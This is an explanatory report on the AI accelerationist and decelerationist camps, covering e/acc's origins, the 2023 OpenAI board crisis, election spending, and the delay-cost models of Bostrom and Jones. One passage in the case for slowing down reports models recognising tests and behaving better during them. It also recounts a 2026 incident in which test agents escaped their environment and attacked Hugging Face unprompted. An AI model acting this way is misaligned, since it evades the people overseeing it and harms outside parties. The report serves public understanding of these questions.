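# Accelerationists and decelerationists in AI: the idea of a race between them, and how to tell who is ahead

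## Where the two camps came from and what "race" means here

Accelerationists think artificial intelligence should be developed as fast as possible, or at least faster than it is now. Decelerationists want to slow, pause or cap its development. Both words spread through the American technology industry in 2022 and 2023, largely on Twitter. Since then, journalists, investors and campaigners have repeatedly announced that one side is beating the other.

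In this debate, "capabilities" means what AI systems can do and, by extension, the research and spending meant to increase it. AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, including humans losing control of it. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. GPT-4 was one when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but it is now far behind the most capable models. Superintelligence means AI that is far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a looser term for AI that can match or beat people across most kinds of work.

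### How the labels arose

The camp worried about AI's risks came first. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, co-founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, began to concentrate on those risks in 2005, and a blog and then a forum, LessWrong, grew up around the same people. The movement stayed small for well over a decade. Rich technologists supported it "the way a prominent financier might support the arts" while they continued to build the technology.

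Many of its champions belonged to effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to work out, by evidence and calculation, how to do the most good. During the 2010s the movement turned towards threats that could wipe out humanity, such as nuclear war and pandemics, and the fear that AI could do the same became one of its motivations, as the Gulf Times editorial *Backlash to backlash* (2023) explained.

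"Effective accelerationism" is a jab at that name. A pseudonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos, introduced the phrase in May 2022, along with its abbreviation, e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"). Forbes later identified him as Guillaume Verdon. He has since admitted that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost". In July 2022, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) gave the movement something closer to a founding text, though it wasn't the first. Jezos credits an "original post" by another user, Swarthy, and traces the older word "accelerationism" to the philosopher Nick Land.

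In the notes, Jezos and bayeslord argue from thermodynamics to free markets, but their choice of opponents is more relevant to the history of the labels. They set themselves against "anti-AGI factions of EA" and, near the end, offer counter-points to "proponents of deceleration and AGI alarmists". That language led easily to "decel", which e/acc's supporters used for anyone they thought passive or overcautious about the future. The Gulf Times editorial repeated the broadest definition of a decel, which is anyone who stands in the way of progress.

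Accelerationists chose their own name, but "decel" is an insult given to the other camp by people who disliked it. This difference makes it harder to tell who is ahead. Accelerationists can identify themselves by putting "e/acc" in a Twitter bio, and the investor Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, have both endorsed the label. For decelerationists, an outside observer has to decide whom the label fits.

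The insult also suggests a cleaner split than e/acc's founders described. Bayeslord complained about tweets claiming that the movement opposed work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human aims. "We think reliability engineering is valuable work," bayeslord wrote, and added that he wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". By this account, a person can fund safety research and still be an accelerationist.

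Decelerationists gained a public demand in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop developing anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than a thousand people signed at first, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of AI research, and Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI. In May the Center for AI Safety published a statement warning of the "risk of extinction from AI". Its signatories included leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's DeepMind, companies that were themselves building frontier models.

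The accelerationists got a major document of their own in October 2023, when Andreessen published a "techno-optimist manifesto". *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (Lichtenberg, 2023) puts its length at 5,200 words in 15 sections. The manifesto defended technology against people who blame it for lost jobs and a degraded society. A month later, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive.

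### The OpenAI board crisis

At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a nonprofit board, with a mission to build AGI that is safe and benefits humanity, controlled a company that raised money from investors and sold products. On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of the six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying without further detail that he "was not consistently candid in his communications".

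Read's *The interested normie's guide to OpenAI drama* describes what happened next. Altman's supporters negotiated over the weekend without success. Early on Monday Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced that it would hire Altman and his colleagues to run a new research team. By that afternoon about 90 percent of OpenAI's employees had signed a letter demanding that the board resign. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, signed it too, although he had voted for the firing three days earlier. Late on Tuesday the board gave in. Altman returned, and Sutskever and two other directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats.

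Nobody outside knew why the board had acted, but people offered explanations anyway. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, blamed "some EA, decel, AI safety coup". Andreessen posted "E/acc!" on the Saturday. On the Sunday, Lichtenberg wrote in Fortune that the reason was still not public, but that multiple reports pointed to this quarrel between accelerationists and "doomers". By the end of the year, the Gulf Times was describing the affair as the culmination of a long-brewing clash of worldviews. The affair also introduced the wider public to the vocabulary, and Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* dates e/acc's entry into the mainstream to this moment.

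The evidence that has come out since then mostly points elsewhere.

The earliest denial came within days from Emmett Shear, whom the board brought in as interim chief executive. He wrote that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety". This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Shear may not have had the full story on Sunday. By Tuesday he was reportedly telling people that he would leave unless the board put its reasons in writing.

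A law firm, WilmerHale, then spent about three months investigating why the board had fired Altman. It reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors. According to the summary that OpenAI released in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the board fired Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about safety and security, "the pace of development" or the company's finances. This finding directly contradicts the two-camps story. But WilmerHale's client was a committee of the new board, which existed because Altman had won, and Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI released only a summary of the findings.

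Testimony from the people who fired Altman is better evidence, because they had less reason to hide a safety motive if they had one. Toner and Sutskever testified in 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Toner's account that there was "no one single cause" and that the pattern that troubled the directors concerned Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against each other. These complaints were about how Altman dealt with colleagues and directors. Altman told the court that he considers himself honest and trustworthy.

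The new board's membership fits this explanation better than it fits a war of ideas. Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, was one of the four board members who voted Altman out, and he kept his seat after Altman returned. Accelerationists purging decels would probably have removed him.

Still, safety played a part. According to Fortune (2024), Toner said that matters came to a head after she co-published a paper in October 2023 that showed Anthropic's approach to safety in a better light than OpenAI's. Altman was furious, and she said he then damaged the board's trust by lying to other directors to push her out. Sutskever also linked Altman's conduct to safety, testifying that it was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI, as the radio station 97.9 WEVE reported. The directors most likely acted because they could not trust Altman, which mattered more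 to them than it would have to an ordinary board because they thought the technology was dangerous. Safety therefore explains part of their decision, but there is little to suggest that they voted to slow AI down.

OpenAI was a poor example of a clean split between the two camps. Read pointed out at the time that the company's mission was both accelerationist and "doomer", since it was trying to create AGI before anyone else partly because it thought AGI might destroy the world.

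### Three things people call a race

That combination makes no sense until one separates three contests that all go by the name of "race".

In the race to build, companies or countries compete to have the most powerful AI first. This is the oldest and most literal meaning of "race", and the one people use when they talk about tech giants racing each other or America racing China. People with opposite fears take part in it. OpenAI's founders wanted to hurry for safety reasons, to reach superintelligence before a government or a corporation built a malign one.

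The race between capabilities and safety research is about whether anyone will know how to control very powerful systems by the time they exist. It has no teams in the ordinary sense. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute was talking about this race when he said in Marketplace's *For some “AI accelerationists,” the goal is superhuman intelligence ASAP* (2025) that people were "much closer to getting to advanced AI than knowing how to control it".

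In this report, "race" means the contest between accelerationists and decelerationists for influence over laws, company decisions, money and public opinion.

Influence is hard to measure, so commentators often compare the money, researchers or papers devoted to capabilities and safety research, and judge whichever side has more to be ahead. But the contest for influence and the contest between the two kinds of research can move in opposite directions. If a company doubles its safety staff so that it can release models sooner without embarrassing accidents, safety research gains ground, but so do the accelerationists. If a government caps the size of new models, decelerationists win about as large a victory as they could hope for, without any increase in safety research.

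The race to build AI is a poor measure of which camp is ahead, for similar reasons. Development can speed up because rival companies fear each other, even if accelerationists have persuaded no one.

### The verdicts so far

People have still declared a winner. The best-known declaration came from Kevin Roose, a New York Times technology columnist, the week Altman returned. "Team Capitalism won. Team Leviathan lost," he wrote in *A.I. Belongs to the Capitalists Now*, which Portside reposted in full. By "Leviathan" he meant those who saw AI as something like an alien life form. He ended with "the utopians are in the driver's seat". His evidence was Altman's reinstatement and the names of three directors. Gizmodo's *After OpenAI’s Blowup, It Seems Pretty Clear That ‘AI Safety’ Isn’t a Real Thing* reached much the same conclusion from the same events, that AI safety had "flunked its first big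 test", but conceded that the reasons for the firing were not public and that insiders denied a safety motive.

Roose's argument still partly holds despite what later emerged about the board's motives. He argued that cautious voices on the new board would no longer have a veto or be able to shut the company down overnight. That is a loss of influence whatever the old directors' motives were, but only at one company. To extend his conclusion to the whole industry, Roose argued that people who wanted to slow the technology down were unlikely to keep governing it when so much money was at stake. That may be true, but it can't be established from who sat on one company's board.

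Governments and executives met in Paris in February 2025 for the AI Action Summit. Chaudhry noticed "the complete absence of any language on large-scale risk" in its declaration, whereas the declaration from a similar summit in Britain in 2023 had included some. When Marketplace asked what this meant for the accelerationists, he said it was not necessarily a sign that they were winning, though things were shifting. His employer had published the pause letter, yet he neither sounded the alarm nor denied the setback. His verdict is the most careful of these, and the omission hardly supports a stronger one.

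By 2026, people judging which side was ahead had turned to elections. Both sides now had super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns but may not give to candidates. In June, Fortune (2026) looked at 35 contests and judged that AI companies, whichever side they backed, were getting very little in return. In October, Hashim and Irwin (2026) compared the two sides' fundraising in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. They wrote that Leading the Future, the main accelerationist super PAC, had reported no new donations for the quarter and that safety groups had become major funders.

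After the November midterms, commentators gave more forceful and conflicting verdicts. Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) reported that well-funded "pro-acceleration groups" struggled to turn their spending into victories. Politico's *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) described the Democratic wave as a repudiation of Silicon Valley's biggest donors. The Blaze's *Don’t be fooled by Bernie Sanders — tech won the midterms* (2026) argued the opposite, citing a survey in which AI and data centers ranked 19th among voters' issues.

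Even a count of election winners does not show which side is ahead. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Public First, the leading safety group, had 10 winners among the 17 candidates it backed, and Leading the Future had 41 among 48. But Leading the Future had backed many candidates in safe seats, and both groups claimed success.

It is also somewhat unclear whose victories these were. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) divides AI politics into six factions and objects that the usual labels for the super PACs, "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety", hide them. The most lopsided record she reports, citing Politico, belongs to two groups that set out to defeat 11 candidates, all of whom lost. She classifies both groups as "AI Populists", a separate faction from "AI Safety".

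## The case for faster AI development

Accelerationists agree that AI should advance faster, but their reasons are largely unrelated. One may argue from thermodynamics and another from the needs of cancer patients, and refuting the first argument does not refute the second.

### The argument from physics

The founding notes of effective accelerationism, by Jezos (Guillaume Verdon) and bayeslord, begin with the physicist Jeremy England's idea of dissipative adaptation. Roughly, matter with a steady source of energy tends to rearrange itself into forms that capture and use up more of that energy. Jezos and bayeslord infer that the universe favors futures in which matter gets ever better at this. In their account, life copies itself because more copies use more energy, and intelligence helps living things find resources sooner. They describe companies and states as larger organisms competing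 for the same resources, and capitalism as "a form of intelligence" because it moves resources towards whichever of those organisms are most useful to civilization.

They conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" and speed up the process. They say they have no particular loyalty to biological life, and Verdon expects intelligence to leave biology behind to spread to the stars.

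Even if the universe tends toward some outcome, it doesn't follow that people should help bring it about. A reader replied below the notes with the example of a doctor who could treat your mother's cancer but won't, because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. The doctor may be right about the nutrients, but that is no reason to let her die. The same disagreement appeared in the comments on Katja Grace's *Winning the power to lose* (2025), a LessWrong post about accelerationists. There lumpenspace, an admirer of Nick Land, wrote that more intelligence is good up to the point where there is nothing else. Another commenter, dirk, answered that it would be odd to "learn to love the thresher" if natural selection is going to crush everything dirk loves.

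The argument from physics is also weaker than it looks. The second law of thermodynamics determines the direction of a process but not its speed, so nobody can use it to decide whether to build a powerful AI in 2027 or in 2040. Even *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, an essay sympathetic to the movement, concedes that explaining how life and consciousness emerge will probably require new physics. Evolution doesn't reliably favor intelligence either. A commenter under Grace's post pointed out that brains use energy, and that a species loses out if this energy use outweighs the benefit.

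The notes contain a better argument, which doesn't depend on the thermodynamics. Regulators have to work from simple models of a society that is too complicated, and too hard to observe, for anyone to steer. Top-down control also reduces the variety that selection needs. Jezos and bayeslord cite Fisher's theorem, a result in genetics, which holds that a population's average fitness rises faster the more its members differ in fitness. They would let companies try many things and let the market keep what works. Economists have long made much the same argument against central planning.

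That is good advice when failures are small, because the rest of the economy can learn something when a thousand startups go bankrupt. But nobody would be left to learn from a failure that killed everyone. Jezos and bayeslord reply that holding civilization in a "static equilibrium" is itself a recipe for disaster. They may be right, but the 2023 pause letter asked for only six months, which is far from a static equilibrium.

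### Regulation and the large firms

In June 2023, four months before his manifesto, Andreessen (2023) published an essay rejecting the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity. He compared supporters of AI regulation to two groups that supported Prohibition in the United States: Baptists, who thought alcohol was wicked, and bootleggers, who got rich from the ban. In his analogy, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear an AI catastrophe, and the bootleggers are companies that want rules only they can afford to follow. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually get what they want, which is protection from competitors and eventually a cartel.

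He had a plausible example in Sam Altman, who had recommended licenses for AI systems above a certain level of capability, although Altman too said he opposed regulatory capture (Fortune, 2023). OpenAI can pay lawyers to get a license much more easily than a five-person startup can.

But this objection applies only to certain kinds of rule. If a government limited only the very largest training runs, it would restrict OpenAI and its closest rivals but not a five-person startup, so it would be strange for a cartel of the leading companies to want such a limit. A few companies can also come to dominate a market without rules, since few can afford to train a frontier model. Andreessen has a financial interest in the debate too, because his firm invests in startups that gain when regulation is light.

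Accelerationists reply that governments rarely pass rules as they were first proposed. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists, among the ways a push for a pause could go wrong, a badly designed law that adds paperwork and slows useful products without reducing the real danger. Accelerationists welcome Nick Bostrom's support on this point because his 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the fear of AI. But the risk of bad regulation is mostly a reason to write rules carefully, and someone could accept the whole argument and still think that AI is moving too fast.

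### What a year of delay costs

Marc Andreessen's manifesto of October 2023 makes the simpler argument that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives." In the same passage, which Fortune quoted at the time, he called deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. He thinks medicine is in the "stone age" compared with what humans and machines could achieve together, according to Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023). He also names as an enemy the precautionary principle, which asks people to hold back a technology until they know it is safe. He blames it for keeping nuclear power from wide use, which he considers perhaps the worst mistake Western society has made in his lifetime. The example makes a fair point, because the victims of a technology that never arrives are hard to see. People noticed Chernobyl much more than they notice deaths from coal smoke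 that nuclear power might have prevented.

Fortune (2023) questioned whether anyone is seriously asking for slower AI in science and medicine, and objected that AI could also end lives.

Accelerationists can argue that it may be impossible to slow the dangerous AI systems without also slowing some cures. A general-purpose system that can do the work of a whole laboratory would probably speed up medicine the most, and it is also the kind that frightens people. Specialized programs, such as those that predict the shapes of proteins, are less worrying, but a new treatment also needs trials, factories and hospitals.

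Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.78% of a world population of 8 billion. Suppose that powerful AI would either end nearly all of these deaths as soon as it arrived or kill everyone. Waiting a year would mean that 0.78% of people die who would otherwise have been saved, but it would also allow another year of safety work, which would make the catastrophe less likely. If only people now alive count, the wait is worth it when it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.78 percentage points.

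More generally, if a fraction *m* of people die each year, a delay of *t* years has to cut the risk by more than about *m* × *t*. In the discussion under Grace's post, Logan Riggs rounded *m* to 1%, which simplifies the arithmetic but slightly overstates the case for speed.

| | One-year delay | Five-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths during the delay | 62 million | 310 million |
| Cut in risk needed to break even | 0.78 points | 3.9 points |
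| The same, with Riggs's 1% | 1 point | 5 points |
| If AI would prevent only half of all deaths | 0.39 points | 1.9 points |
| If nine future people count for each living person | 0.08 points | 0.39 points |

These are percentage points, so a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from 10% to 9%. It can't be worthwhile if the starting risk is only 0.5%, because it would need to remove 0.78 points. The break-even figure is slightly lower when the starting risk is high, since some of the people AI would have cured would instead have died in the catastrophe. At a starting risk of 20%, a five-year delay needs to remove about 3.2 points rather than 3.9.

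By the same rule, speeding AI up by a year saves 62 million people, provided it doesn't raise the risk by more than 0.78 percentage points. An accelerationist and a decelerationist could agree on all of this arithmetic, but they would still disagree about how much risk a year of waiting removes, which nobody has measured.

Even if AI-designed treatments take 20 years to reach patients, a one-year pause delays them by a year, so a year's worth of preventable deaths still happens, only two decades later. Some people alive today will have died by then with or without a pause. At the current death rate, that is about one in seven, and the true share is higher because people age. The break-even figure falls by roughly that share. It falls much further if ordinary medicine makes the same discoveries in the meantime, or if AI only ever prevents some of the deaths.

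The rule also implicitly treats the death of an 80-year-old whom AI would have cured as equal to the death of a child in a catastrophe. That is reasonable if AI reverses aging and would give them both centuries more life, but if it would give the 80-year-old only three more years, the rule greatly overstates the harm of delay.

### Whose lives count

Michael Dickens replied to Riggs that the calculation works only for someone who doesn't care about people not yet born, and Riggs agreed. Extinction would take away everyone who might have lived later, while a delay of a few years harms them very little. If nine future people count for every living person, extinction becomes ten times worse, so the break-even figure falls to a tenth, as in the last row of the table. Nine is a modest number for someone who thinks humanity could last for thousands of years. With 999 future people for every living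 person, a five-year delay would have to reduce the risk by only 0.004 percentage points to break even. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that when future generations count in full, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely.

Grace wrote that AI puts most people on the same side, because everyone benefits from a great future and from staying alive. Matthew Barnett, who describes himself as on the accelerationist side, thought that was partly right, but said his disagreements with others often come down to "values and not just facts". Two people could agree on every prediction about AI and still disagree about how bad it is to let their aging parents die while they wait for a safer version.

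Barnett gives most weight to people who are alive now or soon will be. He argued that the unborn are merely potential people, since our choices decide whether they will exist. And if the distant future does count, he sees no reason to count only the humans in it. He is a preference utilitarian, so he judges outcomes by how well they satisfy the preferences of whoever exists, and he expects advanced AIs to have preferences that matter, even ones that look bizarre to us. If AI replaced humanity, he would call it a tragedy for the people who died, but machines would still populate the universe, so most of those extra future lives would not count as lost.

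This is coherent, and I suspect most people would find it alarming.

Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, objected that even someone who shares Barnett's preference utilitarianism should care a great deal about which AI-run world we get, because one could be many times better than another. An accelerationist can answer that nobody knows whether a delay would lead to a better one.

Values don't explain everything, though. Adam Kaufman suggested in the same discussion that some people would happily take a coin flip between death and utopia. Riggs pointed out that the alternative is usually a normal life followed by another chance at utopia. A patient with a year to live might reasonably flip the coin, but most people aren't in that position.

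### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom's 2026 paper models the same trade-off formally. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for a patient with severe heart disease, who can wait for a better surgeon but might die in the meantime. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. Like Riggs, Bostrom counts only people who already exist, and he leaves future generations for another paper.

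His first calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and that with it they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 years. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if the chance of survival times 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any extinction risk below about 97%. This cutoff depends heavily on the 1,400 years, and drops to 33% if AI adds only 20 years to the average life.

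*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* then allows for waiting, since the real choice isn't "now or never". It assumes that safety work reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year while people go on dying. The best launch date comes when the harm from another year of ordinary deaths equals the benefit of another year of safety work. The table shows some of the results when safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year.

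| Assumptions | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | Launch at once | Wait 8.1 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| Later years count less (3% a year) | Launch at once | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 11.3 years | Wait 15.8 years |
| As above, and life after AI is twice as good | Launch at once | Launch at once | Wait 6.7 years | Wait 11.1 years |
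| As above, and extra years matter less to someone who already has many | Launch at once | Wait 1.1 years | Wait 8.4 years | Wait 12.5 years |

A decelerationist could accept the right-hand half of this table. Anyone who estimates the starting risk at 50% should want to wait far longer than the six months proposed in the pause letter.

The waits would also be longer with a more realistic death rate. To get an average of 40 remaining years out of a constant death rate, Bostrom has to set that rate at 2.5% a year, more than three times the current 0.78%. Over a long wait this is defensible, because the people alive today will get older and die faster. Over the first few years it makes waiting look too costly. His formula for the best waiting time is

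*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ],

where *p* is the starting risk, *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the death rates before and after superintelligence. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's 2.5% gives 8.1 months. Putting in 0.78% gives about 11 years, by which time the risk has fallen to roughly 6%. The true answer lies somewhere between, but it matters a lot where, and this one input moves the result more than any of the refinements in the table.

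Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the actual system and can test it before release. So he would hurry to build the first system capable of AGI and then, in many of his scenarios, delay its release by a few months or years. This position is accelerationist about research but rather cautious about release. He also notes that the best launch date differs between people. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from an early launch, so someone who gives their interests extra weight should generally want to move sooner. He doesn't claim that these arguments settle policy.

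### How much risk is growth worth?

Accelerationists often promise abundance as well as cures. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much danger either would justify. His answer depends on how quickly people stop caring about extra money.

In his first model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. Society should keep using it until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the risk, which is 10. In the US, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a year's consumption is about $40,000, so the value today is roughly 6, and society should keep using AI for some time.

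How long society should run the AI depends on the utility function, the curve that relates consumption to wellbeing. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing (economists call this log utility), society should run the AI for 40 years. If people survive, they end up 55 times richer, but the chance of extinction is about one in three. If the value of extra income falls faster and wellbeing has a ceiling, one standard curve implies stopping after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio of growth to risk falls to 5, below the current value of life, and society should switch the AI off immediately, even with log utility. Jones calls both yearly risk figures "completely made up", so the one-in-three chance of extinction is only illustrative.

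Jones's second model is closer to Bostrom's, because it treats launching AI as a single gamble. With the same standard curve and 10% growth, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9%. Making consumption infinite raises it only to 7.1%, because people who already have plenty gain little from having more. But if AI also halves the death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%, the acceptable risk at 10% growth rises to 29%. Jones says that a longer life and a risk of death are in the same units, so a longer life can offset the risk in a way that extra consumption can't.

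*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about growth. If extra consumption loses its value quickly, a planner should tolerate very little extinction risk, however fast AI makes the economy grow. Andreessen was therefore right to talk about deaths, because the case for taking large risks depends on medical advances unless extra consumption loses its value very slowly.

Jones also found that counting the future more heavily doesn't always favor caution. If AI brings infinite consumption but no medical gains, giving more weight to the future cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because future people would live longer too and more of them would be alive at any time, so a planner who adds up everyone's wellbeing has much more to gain. Many people would take this result as a reason to doubt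 that method of adding up wellbeing. Jones notes that people often regard a 10% chance of extinction as worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, while the two are equivalent in his models.

The models leave out the decelerationists' main proposal, which is to wait until the risk is lower. Jones acknowledges this and accepts that waiting may be best until the risk can't be reduced any further. Houlden's extension of *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024) added pauses to the model. The code behind its published table had an error, and a correction in August 2025 showed that pausing is the best choice in some cases.

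### When waiting buys no safety

All of these sums assume that delay makes AI safer. If it doesn't, then a pause costs 62 million lives a year and buys nothing. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, without safety progress, it is best to launch at once even at a 95% risk, and never at 99%. (If later years of life count for less, "never" already wins at 50%.)

Some accelerationists doubt that a pause would make AI safer. Engineers made airplanes, elevators and anesthesia safer largely by using them, seeing what went wrong and fixing it, and a pause would interrupt that process. The obvious reply is that enough people survived the early plane crashes to learn from them, which might not be true of an AI failure. Bostrom distinguishes building a system from releasing it, which helps here because researchers can learn a good deal from a real system without giving it to everyone.

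A pause could even make things worse. Bostrom suggests that chips and algorithms might keep improving while the big training runs are paused, so that AI advances faster when they resume than it would have without a pause. The work might also move to less careful developers or less cooperative countries.

Politicians care most about that last worry, which they usually express as "if we slow down, China wins". Andreessen's 2023 essay ended by arguing that the greatest risk of AI is that China comes to dominate it, and that American companies should build as fast as they can. In terms of the calculation above, an American pause would lead to more deaths and remove little risk, because a government that Americans trust less would build the dangerous system anyway.

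This argument works only if it matters who builds the system. If nobody can control a superintelligence, a Chinese one and an American one are equally bad, and a country gains nothing by building it first. Knight Lee made a related point in a comment on Grace's post. People who want their own country to get there first disagree with their critics mostly about a factual question, which is how badly things would turn out if a rival country built superintelligence. They disagree much less about how to weigh a dystopia against extinction.

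The argument may also help create the race it describes. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race can encourage developers to cut corners on safety and can make conflict more likely. If Washington speeds up because it believes Beijing is doing so, Beijing has a new reason to speed up. Accelerationists can reply that the competitor exists whether or not anyone talks about it. Bostrom adds that a loud campaign for a pause could intensify the same rivalry, because it also draws attention to how important the technology is.

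The United States and China could slow down together. Bostrom thinks a broad international ban would be hard to enforce and might become permanent, but he sees some chance for a limited deal if American and Chinese projects are about equally advanced when dangerous systems are close to being built. Both sides would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest data centers were idle. An accelerationist will say that one side would cheat. Bostrom also lists cheating as a danger, and says mutual accusations of cheating could start a conflict.

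## The case for slowing AI development

Most decelerationists accept some version of the same argument, but their demands range from a worldwide ban on superintelligence to a wait of a few weeks before a company uses a new model to build the next one. Accelerationists, by contrast, agree on what they want but give unrelated reasons for it.

### The argument they share

AI companies know much more about making their systems capable than about checking what those systems will do. They train a frontier model on a huge amount of data rather than writing it line by line, so they have to test it to find out what it can do and how it tends to behave. These tests are getting harder to trust. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, admit that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. A model can also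 learn to recognize a test and behave better during it. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects this awareness to increase in coming models and the main methods of auditing them to work less well.

Decelerationists think that above some level of capability, engineers could no longer fix their mistakes afterwards, because a system that can copy itself, hide its activity and break into other computers may be impossible to switch off. Their best recent example is from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents escaped the test environment and, without being asked, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026)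 that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objected that he never explains how he arrived at this forecast, and that OpenAI had deliberately disabled its usual safeguards for the test. Both points are fair. The attack is good evidence that agents will pursue a goal in ways nobody wanted, but weak evidence of how much damage a later swarm could do. Still, the case for delay doesn't depend on certainty, because by Bostrom's arithmetic even a small cut in extinction risk can justify waiting a year.

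A company that slows down alone loses customers and investors to competitors that don't. Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI's training pause in September came at "a real competitive cost", and that they make such decisions without knowing whether other labs hold to similar standards. Every company might prefer that they all slow down, but each does better by carrying on, whatever the others do. To slow down together, the companies therefore need either an agreement they can check or a law.

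Katja Grace made an early case for slowing AI development in her essay "Let's think about slowing down AI", published in December 2022, three months before the pause letter. Many people who worried about AI then regarded slowing it as hopeless, but Grace thought they had given up without examining whether it could be done. She pointed out that societies have held back human cloning, nuclear power and geoengineering despite their possible benefits, and that biologists in the 1970s agreed to suspend some experiments with recombinant DNA. She also doubted that AI was an arms race, because a competitor who understands that winning could kill them has little reason to hurry.

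How long a slowdown should last depends on how long it would take to learn to control very powerful AI, and decelerationists' estimates of that differ by years.

### Bans, pauses and defensive technology

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want the strictest limits. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that training gives an AI drives that nobody chose, that a superintelligence with such drives would take the resources people need to live, and that researchers wouldn't get a second try. They call for a treaty to stop work on superintelligence everywhere. They suggest making it illegal to own more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring, or to publish research that makes AI training more efficient. If nothing else worked, they would have governments destroy a data center that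 broke the rules.

The Future of Life Institute organized a milder statement in October 2025. Its signatories, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Nobody has defined how broad the consensus or how strong the support must be. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

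A person can support a ban on superintelligence and still want better chatbots and medical software. But nobody knows beforehand which training run would produce superintelligence, so a cautious lawmaker has to set the limit well below that level and will forbid some harmless systems too.

The 2023 letter avoided this problem by proposing a fixed pause of six months, which labs would use to write shared safety rules. It called on governments to step in if the labs refused. A fixed date is easy to check, but it doesn't depend on whether the safety work is finished. Amodei thinks the idea "made little sense back then" because the models of 2023 were too weak to show the problems that researchers wanted to study. He compares studying those models to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable objection to pausing for research, but it is less convincing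 against pausing to write laws and set up regulators. Amodei himself now lists time for public debate among the benefits of slowing down.

Nick Bostrom proposed a different approach in 2002, which he called differential technological development. He argued that people should delay dangerous technologies and speed up the ones that protect against them, because the order in which technologies arrive can matter more than the date. For example, it would be better to invent a fast way of making vaccines before an easy way of making viruses, even if both come eventually.

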